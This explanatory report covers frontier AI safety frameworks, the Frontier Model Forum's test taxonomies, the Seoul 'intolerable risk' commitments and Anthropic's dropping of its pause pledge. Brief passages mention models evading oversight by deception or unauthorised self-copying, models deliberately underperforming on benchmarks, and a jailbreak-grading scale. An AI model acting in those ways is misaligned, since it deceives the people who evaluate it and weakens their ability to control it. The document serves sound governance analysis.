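# The shared vocabulary of frontier AI capability assessment: "intolerable", "threshold", "uplift" and "critical"

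## The companies, the Frontier Model Forum and the documents they write

Frontier AI capability assessment means finding out whether a newly trained, general-purpose AI model could help someone cause severe harm, for instance by building a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, do much of this testing on their own models. They report the results in a small shared vocabulary, in which a risk is "intolerable", a model has crossed a "threshold", it gives a malicious user "uplift", or its abilities are "critical". Much of the effort to settle what these words mean goes through one organisation, the Frontier Model Forum.

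### The Forum: members, money and method

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023. Their joint announcement (Anthropic, 2023) gave it four jobs: advancing safety research, identifying best practices, sharing knowledge with policymakers and others, and supporting uses of AI against large social problems. A Fortune article published the same day, *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members* (Confino, 2023), called it "what may be the first true A.I. lobby", though the Forum describes itself on its *Our mission* page as an industry-supported non-profit that does no lobbying. Its US tax status, 501(c)(6), is for business associations rather than charities. The Forum does give its views to government. Its *Publications* list has five comments to US agencies and officials, and June 2026 testimony to a House subcommittee.

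Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum in May 2024. The publications list runs to July 2026 and includes no announcement of a later member, so the Forum appears still to have six members. According to the Forum's *Membership* page, a firm must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing their risks, have a review process that can delay or suspend a release, and support the Forum financially for at least three years. For membership purposes, a "frontier" model is one that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. Because this definition is relative, a model no better than one already in wide use a year ago does not qualify, whatever it can do.

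Members' fees pay for all of the Forum's work. Its first tax return, reproduced by the data site Siviq, covers July 2023 to June 2024 and lists $2.0 million in membership dues and a little over $1.0 million in spending. The executive director, Chris Meserole, had no staff until March 2024. Revenue in the following financial year was $3 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). Each voting member appoints one director, and four of the six directors in that report hold posts in policy or global affairs at their companies. Trade associations normally work like this, but it means that the companies whose models the Forum writes about choose the board that oversees the writing.

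By the end of July 2026 the Forum had published eighteen short issue briefs and five longer technical reports. The first brief, *What is Red Teaming?* (October 2023), defined red teaming, in which testers play the attacker. *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* (July 2024) shows the Forum's working method most clearly. It opened a series based on interviews and workshops with safety experts at the member firms, and the Forum promised to include outside researchers' input "where possible". Outsiders seem to have had a more established role in the work on biology, where a working group of internal and external biosafety experts met regularly and contributed to three briefs. According to the Forum's *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* page, the group that deals with company policies also draws on internal and external experts.

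The Frontier Model Forum's 2024 series of briefs aimed to document practices across its member firms. The Forum conceded that the science of measuring AI safety was immature and offered little consensus to draw on. The briefs are therefore better evidence of what the member companies can agree to publish than of which practices work.

A second body may soon take over part of this job. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that the biggest AI companies were working on a standards body modelled on the self-regulatory organisation that oversees US brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which relies on unnamed sources, put the hoped-for launch at the end of 2026 or early 2027 and said the body would have no government oversight. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*,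 a Chinese summary of that story by 李, adds that the body would support outside testing before release, accredit auditors and write the standards for deciding which models need evaluation. If the plan goes ahead, the vocabulary will have more demanding users than the readers of issue briefs, because auditors need terms they can check.

### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which severe risks it tests for, what result triggers action, and what the action is. The Frontier Model Forum's June 2025 report *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* traces these policies to late 2023, when Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI published a test version of its Preparedness Framework, and the research organisation METR published a primer on the idea. Sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to write such policies.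 By April 2025 the Forum counted twelve frameworks, half of them from non-member companies.

The members' documents go by these names:

| Company | In the Forum since | Its safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023 (founder) | Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Google | 2023 (founder) | Frontier Safety Framework |
| Microsoft | 2023 (founder) | Frontier Governance Framework |
| OpenAI | 2023 (founder) | Preparedness Framework |
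| Amazon | 2024 | Frontier Model Safety Framework |
| Meta | 2024 | Frontier AI Framework |

Among the non-members, Nvidia has a "Frontier AI Risk Assessment" and the start-up Magic an "AGI Readiness Framework". The Forum has also changed its name for these documents. In April 2025 it called them "frontier AI safety frameworks", but two months later it had dropped the word "safety".

The content of these frameworks is more settled than their name. In the June 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum found that every member's framework covered at least two of three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and models that act on their own in dangerous ways, including by speeding up AI research beyond anyone's control. It also listed criteria for including a risk in a framework. The model must add to the danger that existing tools already pose, the harm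 must be severe and large in scale, there must be a credible path to it, and it might come suddenly or be impossible to reverse. The Forum admitted that developers had no standard quantitative definition of severity. Its own description was severe harm to many people, or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars.

The core of a framework is an if-then rule. The following example shows how one works, using an imaginary company and model.

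Before the model exists, the company's staff think through how someone might misuse it, an exercise called threat modelling. They settle on one scenario, in which a person with modest computer skills uses the model to break into the control system of a water utility. From this they write a rule: if a model can carry such a person through most of the attack, then the company will not release it until safeguards reliably prevent that. The "if" half is a capability threshold, a described ability that obliges the company to do something once a model has it. (Companies use several kinds of threshold and several names for them.)

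An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. To find the upper limit of a model's ability, testers run evaluations before anyone adds protections, using the best tools and prompts they can find. If the model completes 14 of 20 practice tasks, that score alone does not settle whether it has crossed the threshold, because the threshold concerns helping a person through an attack and the score measures performance on laboratory exercises. Specialists have to judge whether the tasks were realistic, whether the six failures were the steps that matter most, and how far the same person would have got with a search engine. The tests and this reasoning together make up a capability assessment.

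The "then" half now applies. The company adds several safeguards, which are measures that limit harm from a model's ability. It trains the model to refuse such requests, monitors what customers do with it, restricts some functions to vetted customers, and protects the model's files from theft. Testers then try again to get the forbidden help. If they succeed in, say, 3 of 200 attempts, senior staff must decide whether the remaining risk, called the residual risk, is small enough. They can release the model to everyone, release it to a few customers, hold it back or stop training it further. If the specialists had concluded that the model fell short of the threshold, the company would have released it with its ordinary protections and faced the same questions with its successor.

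The Frontier Model Forum reported the same two-step sequence, with variations, across its members' frameworks. It argues that this design lets a company set the trigger before the danger exists, and so avoid spending on safeguards too early or too late. This is an advantage when the ability has never been seen. But it also means that someone has to write the trigger in words before there is evidence, and the Forum acknowledged that estimates of these risks are mostly qualitative. The final release decision is also a judgement, which combines the capability assessment, the expected strength of the safeguards and how well society could absorb the harm.

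The imaginary company had to interpret its rule twice. Specialists decided that 14 out of 20 meant "can carry a person through most of the attack", and managers decided that 3 out of 200 met the standard of "reliably prevent". Another company with an identically worded rule could decide either question differently.

### When a word is shared

The Frontier Model Forum recognised part of this problem in December 2024, when its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* noted that current evaluations "differ substantially in their methods, purpose, and terminology" and offered a first classification of tests as a remedy. Four months later the Forum argued for harmonising how companies carry out their frameworks, so that people would know what to expect of a developer and could compare one company's assurances with another's. The benefit it ranked highest was helping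 to turn general security principles into consistent practices that can be evaluated and improved.

Companies also have a more practical reason to share a vocabulary. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", which the Forum defines as abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society. A warning about such a capability is of little use to a company that cannot tell what the sender tested, or how strong a result had to be before the sender counted it as a concern.

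Using the same word is only the start of sharing a meaning. Three checks separate the levels:

- **Same wording.** Do the companies use the same term, and define it in much the same way?
- **Same measurement.** Do they test for it in the same way, with comparable tasks, comparable testers and the same assumption about what people could do without the model?
- **Same verdict.** Given the same model, would they reach the same conclusion?

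Two systems can use the same word for the same quantity but set different thresholds. Shops in the United States and the European Union both label eggs "large" by weight, but the minimum is about 57 grams in the United States and 63 in the European Union. A 60-gram egg is therefore large in Chicago and medium in Paris, and both labels are correct. A shopper who compared only the labels wouldn't learn that the thresholds differ.

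For AI models the problem usually arises earlier, at the second check. A rival could copy the water-utility rule exactly but test the model by recruiting volunteers with modest skills, letting half of them use it, and comparing the two groups, rather than giving the model 20 tasks. The result would be a difference between groups of people, and no conversion table links that to a score of 14 out of 20. The two companies might still agree that the model is over the threshold, which would be reassuring about that model but little evidence about the next one.

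The third check is also the hardest to carry out. Companies apply their frameworks mainly to their own models, so a model is seldom formally assessed under two frameworks. An outsider usually has to compare one company's published results with the wording of another company's framework and guess what the verdict would be.

The Forum's latest project goes beyond a glossary to a common score. It has released a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the scheme. Raters give a jailbreak zero to three points on each of four counts: how much ability it unlocks beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it serves, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The points combine into a grade that runs from low to critical. The Forum is taking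 comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then. Even if every company adopted it, two companies could correctly rate the same jailbreak in 2026 and 2028 and reach different scores, because the existing tools used for comparison would probably have improved.

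## "Intolerable" risk in the Seoul commitments of 2024

Many of today's safety frameworks exist because of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made on 21 May 2024, the opening day of an AI summit in Seoul. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea, which hosted the summit, announced the commitments. They are voluntary, and the text sets no penalty for breaking them. The companies promised to act when a risk becomes "intolerable", and each was free to decide what that meant.

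### What the companies signed

AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, holds the full text of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The text has eight numbered paragraphs and uses "intolerable" only in paragraph II, where the companies commit to setting thresholds at which severe risks from a model, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They also commit to checking whether a model has crossed a threshold and how close it is to crossing one.

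The phrase "would be deemed" does not specify who decides that a risk is intolerable. The surrounding duties all fall on the company, which writes the thresholds, assesses its own model against them and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. The law firm Freshfields names the company explicitly in its summary, describing the thresholds as marking risks "deemed by it" to be intolerable. The commitments also do not define "severe".

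Paragraph II puts four conditions on the company's judgement. The company should set its thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate". The thresholds should be consistent with the international agreements that the home government has joined, which for most countries would include the treaties banning biological and chemical weapons. The company should also explain how it chose the thresholds and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk.

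A company's home government is the one where it has its headquarters, so Mistral would consult the French government and Zhipu the Chinese government. Those governments need not agree, and "as appropriate" lets the company decide whether to consult its government. The explanation of how thresholds were chosen and the examples of intolerable risk are more useful, because an outsider could compare a new model with them. A closing note adds that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but doesn't specify who would do so.

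Paragraph IV contains the duty to stop. A company must set out in advance what it will do when a model reaches a threshold, and may continue developing and deploying the model only if it assesses that the residual risk would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards can keep the risk below the threshold. The paragraph has no exception for cost, a model's benefits or competitors' actions.

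Paragraphs II and IV don't quite fit together. Paragraph II places the threshold on risk before safeguards, but paragraph IV requires the risk after safeguards to be below that threshold. The imaginary company's model crosses its water-utility threshold if it can guide an unskilled person through most of the attack. Training the model to refuse such requests leaves the underlying ability in place, so the model is still over the threshold. A strict reading of the rule would therefore forbid every such model, however well protected. On a looser reading, safeguards can bring the model back under the threshold, but the company then needs a way to measure the remaining risk, which its threshold doesn't provide. The text permits both readings, since companies may define thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the setting in which people use the model, or other factors.

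The commitments also let companies' approaches "evolve" as the science does, provided the companies publish updates with their reasons. Companies may withhold information if releasing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They must explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing their risks, so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so.

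### Who signed

The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the sixteen original signatories. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Four more joined on 7 February 2025, days before the follow-up summit in Paris. According to the regulatory news service MLex (2025), they were the chipmaker Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI.

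Other Chinese developers made similar promises at home. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, compared a set of Chinese AI safety commitments with the Seoul text and found similar language on red teaming for severe threats, openness about what models can do, and organisational structures for security. DeepSeek signed the Chinese commitments but not the Seoul ones.

### The governments' version

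Governments made their own commitment at Seoul on 22 May, when ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union signed a Ministerial Statement, reprinted in the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024) described this as the first time countries had agreed to develop "shared risk thresholds". Michelle Donelan, then the UK technology secretary, said companies would set the thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would together set the thresholds at which risks become severe.

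The statement itself is more cautious. The ministers "plan to collaborate" with companies, academics and civil society to identify thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the summit in France. No country undertook to adopt a threshold or apply one to a company. The ministers also used the word "severe" and never "intolerable". "Severe" marks the point where a risk needs safeguards, but leaves open when a company would have to stop.

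The ministers did agree on two examples of abilities that could pose severe risks. A model might meaningfully help non-state actors make or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The examples do not include cyberattacks, which caused so much alarm in 2026. China took part in the discussions but did not sign, although Zhipu had signed the companies' commitments a day earlier.

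The Paris summit of February 2025 produced no shared thresholds. The governments that signed its closing statement noted the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits, then turned to other subjects. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. No shared thresholds seem to have emerged since. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, as quoted by METR, has each company define its own risk tiers and decide which risks are acceptable.

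By the summer of 2026, the lack of an agreed threshold was causing practical problems. Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause, each on the condition that the other leading companies stopped too. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme AI risk, pointed out that these proposals didn't specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) also describes a case in which a government overrode a company's decision to release a model, with no threshold agreed between them. Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026 after adding safeguards, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended under an export-control directive, citing national security.

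### Which frameworks appeared, and in what words

The companies' deadline was the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI already had frameworks from 2023, and several other companies, including Meta, published theirs around the deadline. Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that ten of the sixteen original signatories, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. The ten include companies that had published documents, since Meta had released a framework and xAI a draft.

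By December 2025 twelve of the twenty signatories had a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). xAI had replaced its draft, and Nvidia had published a framework after being recorded as missing in an earlier copy of METR's online list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices. In a later copy of the list, six signatories still had nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The Future of Life Institute, using evidence up to 3 June 2026, was still urging Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) to publish a framework.

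The companies that did publish hardly adopted the word "intolerable". It does not appear in any of the passages METR set out in which the twelve companies define their thresholds and state when they would hold back a release, though some may use it elsewhere in their documents. The table gives each company's own description of its limit, with METR's findings on whether the company has conditions for halting a release or development.

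| Company | How it words the limit | Halts release | Halts development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2, since replaced) | risk above "acceptable levels" | yes | yes |
| Google DeepMind | risk of severe harm not reduced to "an acceptable level" | yes | yes |
| OpenAI | risk of severe harm that safeguards do not "sufficiently minimize" | yes | yes |
| Microsoft | a risk that it "cannot sufficiently mitigate" | yes | yes |
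| Meta | a model that uniquely enables a potentially "catastrophic outcome" | yes | yes |
| G42 | failure to reach the required level of protection | yes | yes |
| Amazon | "severe public safety risks" without appropriate safeguards | yes | no |
| xAI | failure to meet numerical "risk acceptance criteria" | yes | no |
| Naver | safeguards not "proven effective" | yes | no |
| Magic | abilities that require "strong mitigations" | no | yes |
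| Nvidia | no capability threshold | no | yes |
| Cohere | no capability threshold | no | no |

Paragraph IV of the commitments covers both development and deployment, but only the first six companies in the table had conditions for halting both. The other half of the published frameworks lacked at least one of these conditions, and Cohere's lacked both. This count is lenient, because METR recorded only whether a condition was present, not how firm it was. Naver's condition, for example, begins "In theory, there may be cases" before saying that some systems should not be deployed.

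The closest thing to a common replacement for "intolerable" is "acceptable". Anthropic and Google DeepMind both used it, and xAI and the EU code both have "acceptance criteria". "Acceptable" can be a stricter standard than "not intolerable". British safety regulators, for example, treat some workplace risks as tolerable without calling them acceptable. Workers put up with these risks for the benefits, and employers must keep reducing them. A company that promised only acceptable risks in this sense would be promising more than it did at Seoul.

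But the companies' definitions don't support such a generous reading. Google DeepMind will deem a model's risk acceptable if, for example, safeguards have brought it to an appropriate level, which the company judges partly, and circularly, by whether the risk "has been reduced to an acceptable level". The same passage lets the company accept weaker protection for a model's files if other models with similar abilities are no better protected, or if it judges that the benefits of releasing the files openly outweigh the risks. Neither consideration appears in the Seoul text. METR's *Common Elements* (2025), the March edition of its comparison, concedes in a footnote that there was no consensus on what counts as an "acceptable level" of risk.

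xAI avoided the circle with numbers. It will deploy a system only if the system answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and lies less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Anyone with the test questions could check those limits, which is what the Seoul text asked for. But 1 in 20 is a measure of how often the model refuses, and the company would still have to show why that rate keeps the chance of severe harm tolerable.

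The companies did not all use the word "intolerable", even though all of them had signed commitments that included it. They had more in common in structure, since nine of the twelve had capability thresholds and all twelve had some kind of safeguards for deployed models.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

The promise in paragraph IV matters only if a company would keep it even when doing so hurt its own interests. Anthropic is the best test case because it made the most explicit pledge and then withdrew it.

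Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul commitments. The policy defined ascending "AI Safety Levels", or ASLs, each a set of protections required for models of a given ability. The company wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its ability to protect them, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

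Under the later version 2.2, if a model needed the ASL-3 protections and Anthropic could not apply them at once, it would first use quicker measures that gave the same assurance. If those were impossible, it would replace the model with a less capable one or, where the problem was the risk of theft, delete the model's files. It would not train any model of comparable or greater ability until the required security was working. None of these steps had a condition about competitors.

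Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, now has a table with two columns of safeguards for each dangerous ability. One column lists what Anthropic plans to do whatever others do, and the other lists what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide safeguards that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It keeps some commitments that apply only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

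For AI that could automate the work of top research teams, the industry column calls for a strong argument that the AI would not make even users backed by a major state significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. In its own column, Anthropic lists research projects, monitoring and published reports, and says it cannot by itself guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

The announcement by Anthropic (2026) and the policy together give four reasons for the change.

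*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, identifies a collective action problem as the main justification. The danger to society depends on what all developers do. If the careful ones stop, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones lose the chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" and said it wanted to prepare for it.

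Anthropic also found its own thresholds hard to apply. It had expected that models would visibly cross a threshold and that this would persuade other companies and governments to act. In biology, it found a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

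Another reason was that government action on safety had moved slowly and the political climate had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. The last was that one company might be unable to achieve some of the protections the old policy envisaged for more capable models. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic wrote that it could have kept its pledge by defining the higher levels loosely enough to pass, but that this would have undermined the policy's spirit.

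Ambiguity alone did not require dropping the pledge, because Anthropic was already applying the stricter safeguards whenever it was unsure, and it said this had proved feasible at reasonable cost. The feasibility argument is stronger, since a company that promises the impossible will eventually have to stop or break its word. But the old policy prescribed stopping in that case, so the argument justifies dropping the pledge only if the collective action problem makes stopping bad.

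That argument also has a weakness, because every developer that believes itself more careful than its rivals can use it, and then nobody stops. The Seoul commitments were one attempt to solve this problem. If every signatory kept paragraph IV and their thresholds were alike, a company that stopped could expect the other signatories to stop at a similar point. Neither condition held in February 2026. The thresholds differed, six signatories had published none, and some strong competitors, such as DeepSeek, had never signed.

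On a plain reading of paragraph IV, Anthropic's new policy falls short of the Seoul commitments, because a promise to hold back a model if rivals do so too is weaker than a promise to hold it back regardless of what rivals do. Anthropic can point to the clause that lets approaches evolve, which covers all eight paragraphs, including the duty to stop. The clause requires public reasons, and Anthropic gave them at length. Read this way, the clause would let a signatory replace almost any part of its promise and still comply.

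Even people close to the policy disagree about what the old pledge meant. An Anthropic employee argued in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), that the company could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The employee accepted that readers could easily have taken the policy as a binding promise. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post quoted an earlier explanation of if-then commitments, in which a company delays a model "if needed" until safeguards are ready, and thought it would be odd to read this as "unless other groups are not also delaying".

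Google had already published a condition of that kind. It wrote in the February 2025 version of its framework, published for the Seoul deadline, that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. In the same month, Meta limited the security measures for its most dangerous models to what was "commercially practicable". The Future of Life Institute concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, some of them by adding conditions about competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share that concern. Their grades reflect this outlook, but Anthropic's own documents show that its pledge is gone. METR's *Published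 company policies* lists four versions of Anthropic's policy after 3.0, and the institute was still asking for the pledge back after the third of them, in May.

### The arguments for and against an open word

Supporters of the commitments in 2024 mostly thought the loose wording was an acceptable compromise. Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed them, including one from China. It is hard to imagine all of them accepting a numerical limit or a foreign government's veto, and nobody knew what the number should be. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at the University of Toronto, welcomed the commitments' "flexibility to allow for change", and Anna Makanju of OpenAI praised their emphasis on refining approaches alongside the science. Anthropic, which had worked longest on such thresholds, later could not tell whether its own models had crossed them, so a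 precise limit agreed by diplomats in 2024 would probably have been wrong.

The wording also gave companies a reason to start writing safety frameworks. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three frameworks, and the December 2025 edition covered twelve. Some of those would have appeared without Seoul, but the public deadline let outsiders see which companies were late.

Several supporters expected the wording to become more precise later. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI predicted that the commitments would speed up work on shared standards and help the public judge individual companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said that regulation would "obviously" have to accompany them. Yi Zeng, who directs an AI research centre in China, wanted thresholds to be "interoperable" across companies and countries. The expectation of more precise wording was too optimistic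 about what companies would do unprompted. The governments never delivered their proposals for common thresholds, and the largest companies have since made some of their promises more conditional.

Critics argue that nobody can show that a company has broken its commitments when the company itself sets, interprets and may revise the terms. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of the twelve frameworks, found their commitments so vague that it was difficult to predict a company's decisions or to determine afterwards whether it had kept its word. The Midas Project also called the companies' risk thresholds, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft, vague and incomplete. Its programme manager, Jimmy Pham, warned of companies "profiting from the reputational benefits of safety promises" without following through.

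Mistral, a signatory with no framework, made a different complaint. It told Axios that letting a few companies decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone else was itself a risk, and that the remedy was to release models openly so that outsiders can examine them. The complaint is self-serving, since openly released models are Mistral's business, but it fairly describes how the companies have applied paragraph II.

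Much of the vagueness, though, comes from what companies left out of their frameworks. The Seoul text called for an explanation of each threshold and specific examples of intolerable situations, both of which a company could supply without agreeing on a shared definition. Meta came close with a list of named threat scenarios, such as a small group with modest skills reliably carrying out complex laboratory work. If all twenty signatories had published a few cases like that, outsiders could have put the same case to each company and compared the answers, even if the companies used different terms.

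## The Frontier Model Forum's classifications of safety tests

Even if every signatory had published specific cases of intolerable risk, outsiders would still have needed to know how each company tested for them. The Frontier Model Forum began sorting those tests into types on 20 December 2024, when it published two classifications that it called preliminary, one for safety tests in general and one for biology. An April 2025 report added a classification of whole assessments, and a February 2026 report added one for cyberattacks. The four classifications overlap, and some words change meaning from one to another.

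### Tests sorted by method and by objective

The Frontier Model Forum's general taxonomy covers tests that developers run before they release a model, and it names three methods: benchmarks, red-teaming and controlled trials. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, usually scored automatically, so testers can rerun it on other models and compare the results. In red-teaming, each tester improvises, which makes results harder to compare but can reveal dangers that nobody thought to put in a benchmark. A controlled trial measures how people perform with the model's help, compared with a control group that doesn't have it.

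The Forum also sorts tests by objective. A maximal capability evaluation is meant to find the upper limit of a model's ability before its developer adds protections, as the imaginary company did with its 20 practice tasks. Testers may use fine-tuning (extra training on selected examples). In a safeguard evaluation, like the company's later 200 attempts to get forbidden help, testers measure what still gets past the protections, mainly by varying the wording of requests. It can be general, such as a search for a jailbreak that defeats every protection at once, or specific to one danger, such as a check that the model no longer helps create new pathogens. An uplift study estimates how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with other resources, such as web search.

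"Maximal" is a stronger word than the definition supports. The Forum advises testers to assume a particular attacker, such as someone misusing the model through its public interface, or someone who has stolen the model's files but lacks the computing power to retrain it much. It sensibly advises against assuming unlimited resources, which no real attacker has. But two companies that assume different attackers can run maximal capability evaluations on the same model and measure different maximums.

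The list of objectives also mixes two distinctions. Maximal capability evaluations test the model with its protections off, and safeguard evaluations test it with them on. Uplift studies are distinguished by their control group, and a developer can run one with the protections off or on. With them off, the study estimates what an attacker who got round the safeguards would gain, and with them on, what an ordinary customer would gain. Every uplift study therefore also belongs under one of the other two objectives, and a company that reports "an uplift study" has not said which. The Forum's own comparison table has columns only for maximal capability and safeguard evaluations. Uplift studies also typically use a controlled trial, so the uplift objective nearly duplicates one of the methods.

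The taxonomy doesn't specify what the control group may use. In July 2024 the Frontier Model Forum suggested comparing a model with web search, and asked for open discussion among scientists about the right baseline, meaning the tools and information people are assumed to have without the model. The December brief also gives web search as an example. A company could give its control group textbooks, an older AI model or an expert to call, and the test would still be an uplift study by the Forum's definition.

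### Four domains for biology

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* keeps the three methods but replaces the objectives with four domains, which describe what a test is about:

- scientific knowledge, meaning general biological facts and concepts;
- scientific reasoning, such as reviewing literature or interpreting a graph;
- hazardous biological knowledge, meaning the detailed knowledge that one step in creating a biological threat requires;
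- automated processes, meaning the model's ability to carry out such steps itself.

The Forum divides hazardous knowledge into six steps: ideation, design, acquisition, build, release and amplification. A developer that has tested only ideation and acquisition can use this list to see which steps it has left out. The Forum treats automated processes as a separate domain, which distinguishes a model's ability to carry out tasks from its knowledge of them. This distinction has mattered more as companies have built agents, which are models that plan and carry out tasks with software tools.

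Safeguard evaluations are no longer an objective in this taxonomy. The brief uses the term narrowly for a kind of benchmark in which testers send harmful requests and count refusals, and more broadly for any test in the four domains that developers run after adding protections.

An appendix applies the method labels to eighteen public documents from 2023 and 2024. The list isn't exhaustive, and the labels record only that a document mentions a method. For tests of biological risk, the labels are benchmarks and a controlled study for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, benchmarks alone for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and a controlled study for Meta's Llama 3. OpenAI's GPT-4o has benchmarks and a controlled study, while o1, released later the same year, has benchmarks and red-teaming. That makes four different combinations of methods for five models. Standardised names made this comparison easier,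 and it showed that the companies were not measuring the same thing.

### Three kinds of assessment

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) covers what a company may conclude from its tests. It uses the Seoul term when it refers to abilities that would pose "intolerable levels of risk" without sufficient safeguards. The Forum distinguishes three kinds of assessment and describes them as common practice across the field rather than any one firm's method.

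A relative capability assessment compares a new model with one that the company has already assessed. Suppose the imaginary company judged an older model safe to release without special protections, and that model completed 9 of the 20 practice tasks. A new, cheaper model completes 6 and also does worse on general tests of reasoning. The company can infer that the new model needs no special protections either. If the older model relied on safeguards to be safe, the same reasoning applies to a new model that is about as capable and has similar safeguards.

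These comparisons take days and rely mostly on automated benchmarks, which suits models below the frontier. They have several weaknesses. A model may score low because it refused to answer or deliberately underperformed, not because it lacks the ability. Benchmarks also saturate, so the best models all score near the top and the test can no longer separate them. A new kind of ability, such as operating a computer, may not show up in old benchmarks. Near a threshold, a small gain in score could correspond to meaningful progress towards danger. The Forum also notes that developers run and score the same benchmark inconsistently, so the method is much safer for comparing models within one company than between two. If a company was wrong about the older model, it will also be wrong about every later model that it clears by comparison.

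The model that completed 14 tasks beat its predecessor, so it cannot pass by comparison. The company can instead use a bottleneck assessment, which tests for a specific ability that experts believe an attack can't succeed without. If novices nearly always fail at one step, testers check whether the model can get them past it. If it can't, the company can argue that the risk is low even without safeguards. Testers often use human experts' scores as the benchmark, and conclude that the model doesn't remove the bottleneck when a novice using it does much worse than an expert. The Forum states that this approach assumes risk may become unacceptable only near expert level.

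A bottleneck assessment can go wrong if the experts picked the wrong bottleneck, because a model that fails at one step may help with another that nobody tested. It usually covers one model at a time, although an attacker could combine a model that is good at ideas with one that is good at details. Its results can also become outdated, since a model that fails with today's tools may pass with next year's. The Forum says one of the most challenging parts is deciding what level of performance means that a barrier has come down, which was the imaginary company's difficulty with 14 out of 20.

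In a threat simulation assessment, testers act out a large part of the scenario from beginning to end, so they don't have to guess where the bottleneck is. The imaginary company might build a replica of a utility's network, recruit forty novices, give half of them the model and count how many in each group succeed. According to the Forum, this is the most direct measure of risk widely available, and it can also help show whether proposed safeguards would be adequate.

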